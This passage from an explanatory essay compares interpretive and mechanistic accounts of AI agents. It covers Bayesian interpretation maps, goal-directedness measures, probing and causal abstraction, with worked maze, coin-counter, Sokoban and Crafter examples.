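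Competence shows much less about an agent trained on a single reward. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not apply to such an agent, because the agent takes no goals as inputs and so cannot choose between bets. The reflex table always outputs "left" at S. Its success shows that "left" is a good choice there, but an experimenter could not tell from the table whether left leads to L, to R or straight to a box.

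Q-values reveal more about an environment's dynamics, though not reliably. In a deterministic environment, the Q-values for one reward often determine the dynamics, as they do in the original maze. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for any number of states from four upwards, there are stochastic environments whose dynamics cannot be determined from one reward, even given the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor. P-learning also needs Q-values to start from, so it cannot be applied to a policy trained by REINFORCE, which doesn't learn them.

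Training on one reward can still involve many tasks, however. A language model may earn reward only for correct answers, but each prompt contains a different problem and so works much like a goal. The theorems might then be relevant if the model succeeded often enough at goals with many steps in an environment whose rules stay the same. Neither Richens and colleagues nor Cifuentes tested a language model. To apply their results to one, someone would first have to specify the environment's states and actions, and then measure how well the model does on the either-or goals that the proofs require, because skill at answering separate questions would not be enough.

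## What it means to interpret a system as having beliefs and goals

An experimenter who works out a transition probability from an agent's bets already knows the agent's goal, because the experimenter set it. Most observers don't know the goal, so they have to attribute beliefs and goals together from the same behaviour. A critic can reasonably ask whether they are discovering anything about the agent or only choosing a way to describe it.

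### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what it is made of. In the design stance, one assumes that it works as its designer intended, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

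Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss when the physical and intentional stances are each useful, leaving the design stance aside. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. By contrast, the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short and predicts a good deal.

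Dennett argued in 1991 that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. On his view, if attributing beliefs and goals to a system captures such a pattern in its behaviour, the attributions are true rather than convenient fictions, even if nothing inside the system looks like a belief. Egan would call "it expects food in box X" a gloss, whereas Dennett would judge it by how well it predicts the system's behaviour.

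In the original maze, the description "it wants the larger reward and knows the way" fits the behaviour of all four agents. For the reflex table, this description is no easier to use than the table itself, which has only three entries. The description also implies that an agent that has found box X empty will go right next time, but the reflex table still goes left. So Dennett could say that the description is true of the planner and not of the table, but only after seeing both in more than one situation.

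### Beliefs that have to obey Bayes' rule

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) require more than successful prediction. Whenever the system's internal state changes, the attributed beliefs must change as a rational reasoner's would.

They start with a machine, which has a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule for what the next state can be. The observer then supplies a model, φ(s | h), which gives the chance of each input s under each hypothesis h about the world. The observer also supplies an interpretation map, ψ, which assigns to each internal state y a probability distribution over the hypotheses. In the simplest case, where the truth about h does not change, the interpretation is consistent if

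ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / Σ ψ(k | y) φ(s | k)

whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′. The sum runs over all the hypotheses k. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule applied to the old belief, and the left-hand side is the belief that the observer attributes to the new state.

An experimenter can test whether a given interpretation meets the condition by measuring how the machine's states change. Virgo and colleagues deliberately leave the environment out of the condition, because a reasoner can be consistent and still be wrong about the world.

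One of their examples is a machine that counts two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. Both counts start at 1, so after 3 heads and 1 tail it stores 4 and 2. Let h be the coin's chance of landing heads. An observer can take the stored counts i and j as the parameters of a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

hⁱ⁻¹ (1 − h)ʲ⁻¹

The machine then believes Beta(4,2), which has a mean of 4/6, or 0.667. By Bayes' rule, another head multiplies the density by h, which raises the exponent of h by one. Adding 1 to the count of heads does the same, so the interpretation is consistent.

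A second observer adds 1 to each stored count before reading it. On this reading, the machine now believes Beta(5,3), with a mean of 5/8, or 0.625. Another head still raises the first parameter by one, so this reading is as consistent as the first. Nothing in the machine settles whether it began by treating every value of h as equally likely, as the first reading implies, or by leaning towards a fair coin, as the second implies.

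Virgo and colleagues describe a third reading, in which the machine is trying to work out whether its coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time. If heads are ahead of tails by k, its belief that the rate is 75% is 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ).

| Reading | Belief after 3 heads and 1 tail | Chance of heads next | Chance of heads next after 350 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as stored | Beta(4,2) | 0.667 | 0.873 |
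| Counts plus 1 | Beta(5,3) | 0.625 | 0.871 |
| Two possible coins | 90% sure of the 75% coin | 0.7 | 0.75 |

The first two readings converge as the tosses accumulate, so the difference between them soon stops mattering, but the third never converges with them. If the coin's true chance of heads were 0.625, the machine's average estimate after four tosses would be exactly right on the second reading and wrong on the others, although the stored numbers are the same. Here the standard for a correct estimate comes from the reading, since the machine never compares its counts with anything. The Q-learner's update rule, by contrast, compares each estimate with reward and so determines what the estimate should be.

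Still, many interpretations fail. Suppose a third observer doubles the stored counts and attributes the belief Beta(8,4) to the machine. After another head the counts are 5 and 2, so the observer attributes Beta(10,4), but Bayes' rule updates Beta(8,4) to Beta(9,4). Under this interpretation, the machine overreacts to evidence.

The condition may exclude too much. If one input can take a machine from the same state to either of two new states, Bayes' rule gives the same updated belief in both cases, so the two new states must get the same belief. If every input can lead from any state to any other, a finite machine therefore has only trivial interpretations, in which its beliefs never change. In the version of the maze agent whose memory cell takes the wrong value on one run in ten, either turn can leave the cell at 0 or 1, so both values must get the same belief, although the cell carries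 about half a bit of information about the room. Real devices and brains are noisy in this way. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, but do not give any.

The condition is too lax in another respect. If the observer says the machine considers some input impossible, Bayes' rule is undefined when that input arrives, so the condition allows any new belief.

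### Adding goals and actions

The counting machine does not act on its counts. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the account to machines that act. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world, only observations that depend on it. The standard solution is to maintain a probability for each hidden state, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and take the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

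On their definition, an observer can interpret a machine as solving such a problem if two conditions hold. The attributed beliefs must follow Bayes' rule, allowing for the effects of the machine's own actions. And in every internal state m, the machine's output ω(m) must be the best action for the belief attributed to that state:

ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m))

where π\* is the optimal policy for the problem. The hidden states and the rewards belong to the interpretation, and the machine never receives the rewards.

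In one example, a machine stores a single number between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. An observer interprets the number as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. If the number is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1, the number changes to 0.648. Bayes' rule gives the same value in a decision problem from the 1970s with a known solution.

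A machine can satisfy both conditions under very different readings. For example, the maze agent with a reliable memory cell turns left at S and then takes the left-hand door. The natural reading is that it believes it is in L, where that door leads to box X, and wants the reward. An observer could also say it believes that turning left leads to R, where the left-hand door leads to no box, and that it wants to avoid rewards. Each action is optimal on this reading too. The second reading attributes a false belief to the agent, but the conditions only require beliefs to be consistent.

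One could rule out the perverse reading by requiring the attributed model to match the real maze. Biehl and Virgo note that work on the free energy principle derives the model from the actual environment. But then no observer could ever say that an agent has a mistaken model. A better way to decide is to let the agent see what is behind the door and keep learning. An agent that wanted to avoid rewards should change its behaviour after finding a few, whereas one that wanted them should carry on.

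### How much behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. This is difficult because a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. If the reward is 1 whatever happens, all actions are equally good, so every policy is optimal. With such a reward, Biehl and Virgo's second condition excludes almost nothing, because any action is a best action for any belief.

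Excluding constant rewards does not solve the problem. Suppose that an observer of the original maze says that the agent gets 0.72 for entering room L and 0.2 for reaching box X, instead of 1 for reaching X alone. The return from going left is 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.9, as before. In general, one can choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for the end of a run, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along any route the additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state that is the same for every route, so the optimal policy does not change. (In this case Φ is 0.8 for L and 0 elsewhere.) No amount of watching the agent in this maze could show whether it values being in L for its own sake.

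Changing the maze could distinguish a planner that values only the boxes from one that values L itself at 0.72. If L became a dead end and both planners knew it, the first would go right, since going right would be worth 0.45 and going left 0, while the second would still go left.

Goals also trade against rationality. A common model of an imperfectly rational agent is

P(left) / P(right) = exp(β × (value of left − value of right))

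where a higher β means that the agent chooses the better option more reliably. An agent that goes left 73.1% of the time has a ratio of e. This fits a difference in value of 0.45 and a β of 2.22. It fits a difference of 0.9 and a β of 1.11 equally well, so the agent may care twice as much and be half as reliable. It even fits a difference of −0.45 and a β of −2.22, in which case the agent prefers right and tends to do what it likes less.

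Beliefs and goals can offset each other in the same way. Suppose that the counting machine, after 3 heads and 1 tail, can buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss is heads. It buys at any price below 0.625 and sells at any price above it, as expected if it believes Beta(5,3) and cares only about money. But an observer who thinks it believes Beta(4,2) can explain the same choices at every price by saying that money is worth only five-sixths as much to the machine if the next toss is heads as if it is tails.

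After one more head, the two accounts give different predictions, provided that the machine's goals stay fixed. The first account attributes Beta(6,3), with a mean of 0.667, which implies that the machine will sell at 0.67. The second attributes Beta(5,2), with a mean of 0.714. Even with the discount on money after heads, the machine should buy at any price below 0.676, including 0.67. If the machine sells, the observer could keep the second account by assuming that the value the machine places on money changes with each toss, but the attributed goal would soon be as complicated as the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

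### What an observer can attribute to a good regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use interpretation maps to repair Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, in which the "model" was only the regulator's policy. They prove that whenever an agent performs a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having and updating beliefs about its environment.

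The beliefs in this theorem are sets of possibilities without probabilities. The observer first chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, a non-empty set of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer then interprets each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the regulating set.

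For example, suppose a thermostat controls the heating in a room that warms by one degree per time step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 19°C or below, turns it off at 22°C or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The observer counts anything from 18°C to 25°C as success. In normal operation, the heating is on at 19, 20 and 21°C and off at 22, 21 and 20°C, and these six combinations form a regulating set. So when the heating is on, the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19, 20 or 21°C.

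One step later, the room must be at 20, 21 or 22°C. If the sensor then reports at least 22°C, only 22°C remains possible. The thermostat switches off, and the belief attributed to its new state is 20, 21 or 22°C. This belief is less precise than it could be, but under the theorem, an agent may forget information as long as it never rules out a state that is still possible.

The observer could have chosen a larger regulating set. The largest one within the good set pairs "on" with every temperature from 18 to 24°C and "off" with every temperature from 19 to 25°C. The thermostat and its goal are the same, but its beliefs now have almost no content.

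The theorem applies even if the agent sees only part of its environment or is more complex than it needs to be. It also covers an organism that regulates its own temperature, and still attributes to it beliefs about its surroundings. It assumes that the system is deterministic and moves in discrete steps, and regulation is guaranteed only if the system starts inside the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues illustrate the drawback of this breadth with a doorstop, which has a single state and succeeds by staying where it is. The theorem attributes to the doorstop an unchanging belief about the door, which they advise against taking seriously. At the other extreme, a detective eliminates suspects as clues arrive, and the beliefs attributed to the detective would change accordingly.

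They acknowledge that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, because the observer decides what to count as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. A system that regulates successfully can therefore always be interpreted as having beliefs, but those beliefs need not affect what it does. In a heatwave, the thermostat would stay in the same state even while its sensor kept registering temperatures ruled out by the belief attributed to it.

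### Agents and devices

If an interpretation always exists, an observer needs some way to tell when it is worth having. Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which responds to its inputs in a fixed way, or as an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

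where A is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed actions, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions base each action on the last move and what is directly ahead, which allows more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The agent descriptions specify which balloon the triangle wants and how often it errs. The table gives −ln D for the device descriptions and −ln A for the agent descriptions, so a lower number means a better fit.

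| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route favours the agent description over the device description by about 940 to 1. For the wall-following triangle, the device description is overwhelmingly better, at least when compared with agents whose goals can involve only balloons. People might instead say that this triangle wants to avoid walls, a goal that the comparison does not include.

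Whether a system looks like an agent or a device can depend on which goals are considered. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description scored 64.5 and the description as an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1. Lower is better, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goal occasionally, the agent description's score fell to 30.3 and the triangle looked like an agent.

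The result also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. A device description may be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. If only program length counts, a device description need never be longer than an agent description by more than the length of the planner, which limits how strong the evidence for agency can be. Penalising computing time removes this limit, but if agents' planning is exempt, nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest an extra penalty for goals. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective. A thermostat is a borderline case because its device and agent descriptions are about equally simple.

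### Goal-directedness as predictive gain

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n options, their measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action) + log n]

Here π_β is the imperfectly rational policy with parameter β for the goal in question, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where "maximum entropy" refers to π_β being the most random policy that achieves a given level of success.

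One example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time. That policy gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

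MEG is 0 for a constant reward, because every policy is optimal for such a reward and so assuming that a system maximises it does not help to predict what the system does. Doubling all the utilities does not change MEG, because the measure uses whichever β fits best. However, MEG does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it, with a negative β, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such scores a minus sign.

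A system's goal-directedness score also depends on which variables the observer uses to define goals. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the goal can be to perform exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. They avoid the problem by letting the observer define goals only over the states of the environment.

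The measure can still give a higher score to a narrower goal than to the one that produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for goal regions of one to four squares in a small grid world with a cliff. As the region grew and the task became easier, the score for the true goal fell. But the score for the goal that best predicted each policy stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest squares and so looked as if its goal was to reach only those.

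### Is the choice of interpretation arbitrary?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from difficulties like these that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

One of their examples is a mouse that looks for cheese where there is none. All its strategies are then equally good, so searching is indistinguishable from wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 when a system cannot affect the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. This objection is correct but less damaging than it sounds, because MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goals.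 The mouse may still want cheese, but an observer cannot tell from its behaviour in a grid that has none.

The problem of granularity is more serious, because many goals fit the same behaviour. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can add conditions to a goal indefinitely. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result, that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. In the maze, an agent that goes left to reach X therefore also scores 0.69 for wanting to be in L.

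Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these methods treat an agent as acting alone. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be reasoning about its opponent in turn. The known methods for such cases quickly require too much computation to be practical.

These objections show that an observer has to choose the candidate goals and the circumstances to look at, but the answer still depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose that box X gives a reward of 1 on half of the runs and nothing on the other half, and that each maze agent inspects the boxes from inside the rooms before it returns to S. The planner goes left when X gives 1 and right when it gives nothing. The reflex table always goes left. For the goal of getting the larger reward, the planner scores 0.69 and the reflex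 table scores 0. For the goal of reaching box X whatever reward it gives, the planner scores 0 and the reflex table scores 0.69. An observer who wanted to describe the reflex table as a reward seeker would have to give up that description or invent a more complicated goal.

In the original maze, where X always yields reward, both agents score 0.69 for both goals. We need the extra situations to tell the goals apart, as we did with the counting machine's bets and the room with the dead end. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be those that still predict behaviour when circumstances change, but they leave this for later research.

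Testing an agent in more situations still does not reveal how it makes its choices. A reflex table with two entries for S, one for when X has given a reward and one for when it has not, would go the same way as the planner on every run and would also score 0.69. If the experimenter added a test in which the rooms lead to each other's boxes, a programmer could add another entry to the table for it.

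## What opening the network shows that interpretation cannot

Anyone who read the reflex table's entries would see how it chooses. A neural network also stores everything it uses, but as thousands or billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what these numbers do by measuring and changing them.

### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose that the maze agent with two identical-looking rooms is a neural network, and a researcher suspects that it keeps track of which room it is in. The researcher runs the agent many times, records its activations in each room, and trains a probe to tell the rooms apart. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

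l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score.

A successful probe may have computed the property itself, so researchers train a second probe on the network's input. If the second probe does just as well, the network need not have computed anything. But a layer with far more numbers than the input can give its probe an advantage. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, therefore suggest another control, in which a random function turns the input into as many numbers as the layer has. If a probe fails on those numbers but succeeds on the layer, the network's computation has probably helped make the property readable.

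Researchers then change the activations. Adding w_k to g raises the probe's score for answer k by w_k · w_k, which is always positive. If w_k is (2, −1), for example, the score rises by 5. An agent that uses these activations as its record of the room should then take the right-hand door in L, as it would in R. Any large disturbance might change the agent's behaviour, so researchers also add random vectors of the same length and compare the results.

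Without this step, a probe could find information that the network does not use, as with the spare copy of the agent's memory cell. Li and colleagues describe a case from 2017 where an intervention did work. Researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing the neuron at 0 made the network produce negative text, and fixing it at 1 made the network produce positive text.

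### Matching a network to a simpler algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this method from one property to a whole algorithm. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a task about four items, in which the answer is yes if the first two and the last two both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm has one variable for each pair, recording whether it matches, and one for the final answer.

In the small example network, two units receive the first pair, x₁ and x₂. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁), so their activations are equal only if the items match. Together, these units correspond to the algorithm's variable for the first pair, and two more units correspond to its variable for the second.

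Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so that the correct output is "different". A researcher now gives the second pair's units the activations they would have had if those items had matched. The algorithm, with its second variable changed to "match", would output "same". The network does so too. In general, the requirement is

τ(result of the network after change i) = result of the algorithm after change ω(i)

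where τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm.

Trained networks seldom have a separate group of neurons for each variable. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not match groups of neurons to the variables in a network trained on this task, but found a match after rotating a layer's activation space. Each variable corresponded to certain directions in that space rather than to particular neurons.

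But a researcher who is free to choose any translation can find an algorithm in a circuit that doesn't compute all of its steps. Suppose a different circuit computes whether the first pair matches and then computes the final answer directly from all four items. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but this can be deduced from the other two values, so under a suitable translation the circuit counts as implementing the original algorithm. The translation is awkward because changing only the variable for the first pair requires rewriting part of the circuit, not just setting a value. Geiger and colleagues report a general theorem of this kind, which Sutter and colleagues published in 2025. If translations are unrestricted, any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it, provided that the network is large enough and its layers lose almost no information.

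This resembles the problem with interpretation maps, where an observer could attribute several different beliefs to the same counting machine. One remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations, but that may exclude too much, since some small recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear way. Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalisation. If a child or a network has learned the matching algorithm with shapes and faces, the same internal variable should also work for up and down arrows. A contrived translation that fits the inputs already tested gives no reason to expect this. They cite work in which finding such variables in a language model helped to predict whether it would answer new versions of a task correctly, such as when prices appeared in a different currency.

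### A standard for learned world models

Li and colleagues use similar ideas to define a world model. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a living room, the input is a camera image, and the model is the robot's position on a simple floor plan. The network contains this model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute the position from the network's internal state.

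They add three conditions. The model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the input gives it. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough linear relations between countries and their capitals, so finding such relations inside a language model does not show that it learned them. The model is *emergent* if no equally simple function of the output gives it. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will obviously contain information about sentiment, so finding that information does not show emergence. The model is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way the model implies.

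The maze agent's memory cell m meets two of these conditions. It is learned, because the rooms look the same, and causal, because changing it changes which door the agent chooses. But it is not emergent, because the agent's choice of door already reveals the value of m.

This definition is about the present state of the world, whereas the extraction theorems were about the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues leave for later work. Their definition is also stricter in one way, because good performance alone is never enough to meet it. They would not say that a program had a model of noughts and crosses if it predicted every position by looking up move sequences in a list.

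### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied the full method to an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. It cannot pull the boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a recurrent design from 2019. It is model-free, yet agents of this design play better when they have extra time before they move, as one would expect of a planner. They have also outperformed MuZero at Sokoban. This agent has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid. It updates these numbers three times before each move, in steps called ticks.

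Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, either of which can be "never". These are facts about the future, so the researchers could establish them only by letting the agent finish the level.

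Their main probe used the 32 numbers for a single square to predict which of the five possible answers was correct, so it had only 160 weights. They scored it with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each answer and then averages over the answers. Accuracy would have been misleading. If the answer for 90% of squares is "never", a probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate, but its macro F1 is only about 0.19.

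The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. Adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the agent stores information about a square at the corresponding place in the network.

When the probe's readings were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel search from both ends. In one example, the arrows first marked a short route for a box. That route turned out to be blocked, and the arrows later marked a longer one. In another, the agent changed which target a box was going to. The arrows also formed paths on boards unlike those in training, such as boards with extra boxes or without the agent.

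The researchers kept the agent still for its first five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks. This shows that the arrows came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely, not that the plans got better. But extra time also helped the agent solve levels. The researchers saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and tested each on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels. The copies whose arrows the probes could read best also tended to solve the most extra levels when made to wait five steps. Longer training could have caused both, so the interventions are the stronger evidence.

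Bush and colleagues designed two kinds of level, each with a short and a long solution. In one kind, the agent could take either of two paths to the boxes, and in the other, it could push a box to its target by either of two routes. There were 200 levels of each kind, counting rotations and reflections. By default, the agent chose the short solution. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for one direction to a single square at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way.

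| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path: probe's vectors | Random vectors | Box takes the long route: probe's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors often worked too, which shows why the control is needed, though their success varied widely from one set to another. The researchers marked only one square of the long route, but in the examples they show, the arrows along the rest of it also changed, as they should if the agent had formed a new plan. This counts against the objection that the agent took the long route only because the short one was blocked. Rerouting boxes was less reliable, especially through the first layer, so something besides the arrows that the probes read there also helps determine where boxes go.

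The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which one path replaced another, and Bush and colleagues call it suggestive. Probes also don't show which weights extend a path from one square to the next, or how the agent drops a blocked path from its plan. Answering those questions would require tracing the circuit. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent without recurrence, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

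The arrows do well by Li and colleagues' standard. Probes read them much less accurately from the board than from the network, the agent outputs only its next move rather than a plan for the whole grid, and changing the arrows changes its behaviour. But they are an unusual kind of world model because they concern what the agent itself will do. An arrow indicates which way a box will go next, but nobody has shown that the agent could use it to predict the result of a push it was not considering.

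This case is awkward for critics who think that predictive language only redescribes reward maximisation. Two agents could earn the same reward in Sokoban even if only one of them had these arrows. An experimenter who knew only that an agent maximises reward would not know which numbers to change to make it take the longer route.

### Does a good value estimate amount to a world model?

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, make a similar claim about a critic. They trained an agent with PPO in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent collects materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls by a point.

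The researchers tested the critic with counterfactual edits, changing one or two details of a game situation and comparing the critic's value estimates. They edited only the input, not the network's activations. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so they made four versions of each situation, with and without a diamond and with and without the pickaxe. A critic that only associated diamonds with reward would value them highly even when the agent had no pickaxe. In 95.61% of 3,483 situations, the critic gave its highest estimate to the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe.

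| Expected ranking | How often the critic agreed |
|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe above the three other versions | 95.61% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe above the three other versions | 87.67% |
| Ripe plant above unripe plant | 99.31% |
| Visible water adds most value when water level and health are both low | 82.25% |
| Visible cows add most value when food level and health are both low | 83.24% |

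Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has an implicit world model. Their results do show that it responds to combinations of inputs, which rules out the crudest alternative. But they took each diamond situation from just before the agent mined its first diamond, when it was facing the diamond with the pickaxe in its inventory and was one action away from a reward of 1. Any accurate value estimate should be higher there than in a version where the same action would fail, so the critic could pass this test without any information about what the world would look like after the action.

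The experiment also does not meet Li and colleagues' standard, because it does not identify an internal state that contains the model. The property in question would probably not meet their other conditions either. A linear classifier could pick out the right one of the four versions of a situation from the input, by adding two yes-or-no values and checking for a total of 2. The critic's output also almost gives the answer, because the estimate is highest when the diamond is within reach.

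An agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, but when stone was visible, the critic usually gave a lower estimate if the agent had the pickaxe than if it did not. Naderi and colleagues attribute this apparent failure to a heuristic. The agent has no memory, so the critic uses a full inventory as a sign that most rewards are gone. When they swapped inventories between early and late situations, the later inventory lowered both estimates in 89.1% of pairs.

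The low estimate may be correct. A critic without memory treats an agent with no wood pickaxe as one that has yet to make its first and can still earn that reward. The "expected ranking" was the researchers' view of what an agent that understood the rules should prefer, and a well-tuned value estimate can differ from it for good reasons.

Changing the rules would be a better test. Suppose a stone pickaxe became enough to mine diamonds. An agent that stored the rule separately could learn about the change in a few situations and revise its estimates for many others. An agent that had only learned the values of combinations would need to experience many more of them. It would have the same problem as the maze's Q-learner, whose values fitted the maze exactly but did not adjust when the rooms swapped boxes.

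Naderi and colleagues also found that 69% of episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. In 71.84% of these cases the critic's estimate was negative just beforehand, and in 99.2% food, water or energy was nearly exhausted. They call the agent's condition depression, but the training rule explains the behaviour without that term. Starvation brings a penalty of 0.1 for each point of health lost, while lava ends the episode with no penalty. If the critic estimates a return of −0.2 and the lava brings 0, the action did 0.2 better than expected, so PPO makes it more likely. The researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, and it stopped walking into lava and got better at the two hardest achievements. The term "depression" only relabels the behaviour, since it adds no prediction to those that follow from the negative estimate and the rewards.

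### Comparing the two kinds of description

The description "it wants the larger reward and knows the way" fits all four maze agents until an experimenter changes something, but a mechanistic description fits only one of them. The table shows the consequences of this difference.

| | Interpretive description | Mechanistic description |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it true | The attributed beliefs and goals fit what the system does, or how its states change | The parts exist and affect each other and the output as described |
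| What would refute it | Behaviour or state changes that do not fit, if the attributed goal stays fixed | Changing a part does not have the stated effect |
| What it predicts in new conditions | Whatever would serve the goal, given the beliefs | Whatever the same parts would produce, including mistakes |
| What it leaves undetermined | Which parts produce the behaviour, and often which pair of beliefs and goals is correct | What the parts are about, and how finely to divide them |

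A model's good fit to behaviour is much weaker evidence for a mechanism than it may seem. Some researchers credit plants and bacteria with cognition because models of cognitive processes fit their behaviour, but Gamboa (2023) argues in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds* that such a fit is not by itself strong evidence for any cognitive process.

The two kinds of description also differ in how easily evidence can refute them. If X stops giving reward and the Q-learner still goes left, an observer can save the interpretation by saying that the agent likes room L. The claim that the agent compares Q(S, left) with Q(S, right) is harder to save. If an experimenter lowers the entry for left from 0.9 to 0.4 and the agent still goes left, the claim is false.

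In new conditions, an interpretation is most useful when the agent is competent. It lets us predict that the planner will go right after the rooms swap boxes, without knowing how the planner stores the maze. For a network with billions of weights, interpretation may be the only practical way to predict anything. But the successor agent switches when X stops giving reward and fails to switch when the rooms swap boxes. Nobody would expect that combination from the agent's goal and its apparent knowledge of the maze, but it follows directly from how the agent stores expected future visits.

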